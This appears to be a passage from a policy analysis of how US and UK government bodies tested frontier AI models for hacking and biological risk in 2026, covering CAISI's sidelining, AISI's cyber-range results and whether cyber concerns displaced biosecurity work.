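A companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dealt with AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people seeking government jobs in the field, summarises both documents. Under the memorandum, the NSA was to help willing companies protect their technology, for example through more secure data centres and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The Energy Department would help plan computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security.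 The memorandum did not mention the Commerce Department.

#### CAISI after the order

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in CAISI, which had been told to stop publishing its test results. On 26 June Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish again where possible. He supported a role for the NSA but wanted it to work alongside CAISI, whose public reports had compared Chinese and American models.

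By then CAISI had also had little part in the biggest decision of the month. Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable to the public. Some officials feared that users could get round its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic shut it off worldwide. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its results had little influence. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and it did.

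CAISI lost its second director of the year in July, when Fall resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST took over temporarily. CAISI still took part in one public assessment that month, a joint test with AISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

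In early August, the White House completed the voluntary arrangement, which Stanciuc (2026) described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* as a framework for testing hacking ability. By the end of the month, the NSA had a key role in carrying it out, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The text was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

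By late October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre had no permanent leader and no new public research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

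### AISI's results

The British institute kept publishing. It reported on Mythos Preview in April. By December it had built much harder tests, and two models had passed the hardest of them.

| Date (2026) | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so |
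| May | A newer version of Mythos | AISI's two ranges of the time | Completed both |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, a better-defended network | Completed in every finished run |

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 of its 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also completed 73% of the expert capture-the-flag exercises. But it could not finish a second range, which simulated an attack on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version finished that range soon afterwards.

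Zero Energy was a better test of what models could do to a real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than the earlier range and, unlike that range, had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

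The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and cautions that the result does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Even so, in under eight months a model went from completing an easy range less than a third of the time to completing a hard one every time.

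AISI also had a clearer way to get its results to people who could use them. AISI designed its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI.

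Safeguards on the leading models may protect companies only for a while. In tests that predated the latest jumps in capability, UK AISI found that freely downloadable models matched the hacking ability of the best closed models after four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

### Were governments ready?

Defenders of the focus on biology can point to how much was already in place in April. AISI could publish a detailed evaluation of Mythos Preview within the month. CAISI had experienced testers and a standard kind of agreement that three more companies were willing to sign. According to CSIS, even the order's plan for voluntary access largely extended CAISI's existing agreements to other agencies.

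It is less clear that the focus on biology deserves the credit. Both institutes had tested for hacking almost from the beginning, so neither had to turn a biology team into a cyber team. Concern about biological risk helped persuade governments to create the institutes, but so did concern about cyber risk.

Biden's reporting rules might have been a better example of spillover, since they covered hacking as well as biology. If they had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to report its hacking tests of a model like Mythos to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025, so in April 2026 the government depended on Anthropic choosing to share the model.

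The American response also shows that officials do not necessarily use a good testing institute. AISI's results reached both the public and cyber defenders in Britain, but in Washington CAISI tested models while others made the decisions. The likely reasons include the White House's quarrel with Anthropic, Bessent's personal interest in the subject and the NSA's greater experience with hacking, none of which concerns biology.

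Trump's order of 2 June, which created tests specifically for hacking and left biology out, came only eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. That speed counts against the idea that years of briefings about pathogens had fixed officials' idea of what an AI threat was.

A critic could answer that officials moved fast because they had been unprepared, and that the confusion of May and June shows how little they had thought about cyber risk. This objection has some merit, but the confusion was mostly about who was in charge and what the government could require, and both questions would have been just as open if nobody had mentioned bioterrorism. Officials' surprise also doesn't prove that they were distracted, because AISI had measured hacking ability for three years and was still caught off guard by how quickly models improved, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity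 test* (2026).

Cuts to CISA explain any weakness in American cyber defence better than the focus on bioterrorism does. The agency had lost about a third of its staff since 2025, and the president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting another $707 million. Nobody seems to have suggested that this money was going to biosecurity.

### A biological "Mythos moment"

SecureBio fears that Washington will be just as unprepared when a model becomes dangerous in biology. It regards Anthropic's early sharing of Mythos Preview as a success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. The 90-minute ultimatum over Fable was the result of officials having to improvise.

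Its main argument is that improvising would be more dangerous in biology, because the threshold is harder to see. A model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code, so testers can watch the whole attack on a simulated network. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and get experiments to work. A dangerous model might therefore help with many steps to varying degrees without clearly crossing the threshold. Officials could be surprised by the timing of the danger and disagree about whether it has arrived. A pathogen can also keep spreading by itself, unlike a break-in at one company.

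As evidence that the moment is approaching, SecureBio cites its own index, which combines scores on several biological tests into one number. The number has risen with successive generations of models, although some newer models score lower because they refuse more questions. SecureBio makes three proposals:

- The government should require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and protect companies from some lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix what it reveals.
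- Testers should agree on standard biological tests, so that a score for one model means the same as a score for another.
- Companies should not give advanced biological abilities to users whose identity they have not checked.

A commenter on the post asked how a higher score on the index would prove that a beginner had become more dangerous in a real laboratory. The question is a good one, given the gap between models' scores on virology questions and the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Cyber ranges have a similar weakness, since real networks have defenders, but they come much closer to a real attack than a written test does. SecureBio sells biological tests, so it would benefit from its own proposals.

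Like SecureBio, Dean Ball expects a biological Mythos moment soon, according to Horizon, although many others are sceptical. Ball was an early critic of Washington's alarm about AI and bioterrorism and later advised the Trump White House.

### Does cyber now crowd out biology?

Critics' reasoning about biology can now be applied to hacking. Mythos suddenly drew officials' attention to hacking and had no direct bearing on biological risk, so it is a cleaner test of crowding out than the slow rise of concern about bioterrorism.

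The order is the best evidence of displacement. A model counts as a covered frontier model only if it is good at hacking, however much it could help someone make a virus. This may make little difference for general-purpose models, since the best hackers among them also tend to be good at biology, and the government could examine their biological abilities while it has access. It matters more for specialised models. A model trained only on viral genomes would never qualify under Trump's order, whereas Biden's set a stricter computing threshold for such models than for any others.

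But the concern about hacking probably did not displace biology. The administration had avoided new oversight of AI before Mythos, so without the alarm about hacking there would most likely have been no order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had not led the testing of models for biological risks, so they did not drop it to take up hacking. Most of the new effort was therefore additional, and biology's share of the government's attention could fall without much reduction in work on it.

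Displacement is more plausible inside CAISI, where about 30 people have to cover everything. If every new model raises urgent questions about hacking, they have less time for pathogens. The little public evidence points weakly the other way. The first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with the company Scale AI, in October 2026, was about chemistry, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 models that Scale tested got about half right, and usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. However, the partnership dates from February 2025, so officials may have chosen chemistry long before Mythos.

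Work on biology continued elsewhere during the year, including at Anthropic and AISI. In the United States, biological testing could also move to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have experts on all four kinds of CBRN weapon and can run classified tests. In 2025, well before Mythos, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the department could run such tests.

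It is hard to tell whether CAISI's staff now spend less time on biology, because CAISI has published no reports since June. The White House stopped the reports during an argument about cyber risk and national security, but the halt also applies to CAISI's findings on biology.
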